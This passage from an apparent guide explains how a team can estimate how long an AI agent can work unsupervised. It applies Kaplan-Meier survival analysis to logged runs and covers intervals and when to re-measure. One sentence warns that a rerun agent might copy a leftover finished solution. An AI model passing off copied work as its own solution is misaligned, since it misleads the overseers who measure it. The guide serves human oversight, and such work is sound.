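| 25 | Mistake | 7 | 77% |
| 40 | Mistake | 5 | 62% |
| 70 | Mistake | 2 | 31% |

At minute 25, seven runs were still under observation, and six of them continued without a problem. Multiplying the previous 90% by 6/7 gives 77%. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each censored run for as long as it was observed and makes no assumption about whether the hazard rises or falls.

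The share drops below 80% at minute 25, so the neglect time is 25 minutes if the team accepts a problem in one of every five runs. If the team could have answered the agent's question in its instructions, it can treat that run as censored at minute 12. The share then stays above 80% until minute 40, which suggests that better instructions might extend the neglect time by 15 minutes.

The ten runs had four problems in 407 minutes, counting each run up to a problem or the end of observation, or one problem per 102 minutes. With a constant hazard, that rate gives an 80% neglect time of 23 minutes, close to the 25 in the table. The four problems occurred after 37 minutes on average, but that average is misleading because it leaves out the censored runs.

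Ten runs are too few for a precise answer. With four problems, the 95% interval for the 23-minute figure runs from 9 to 83 minutes. A hundred runs with 40 problems would narrow it to a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, and a team would need to log about two runs every working day to collect a hundred in that time.

The team should start a new log when the model changes or after a major change to the scaffold or permissions. It can also repeat some old jobs with the new model to check whether a difference in results comes from the model or from a change in the work. Before repeating a job, the team has to restore the files to their state before the first attempt and remove the finished solution, which the agent might otherwise copy.

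Suppose the new model repeats the ten jobs and has two problems in 420 minutes, or one every 210 minutes. That is about half the old rate. But if the two models were equally good, the new one would still have two or fewer of the six total problems about a third of the time by luck. The team should keep checking after 25 minutes until it has logged more runs.
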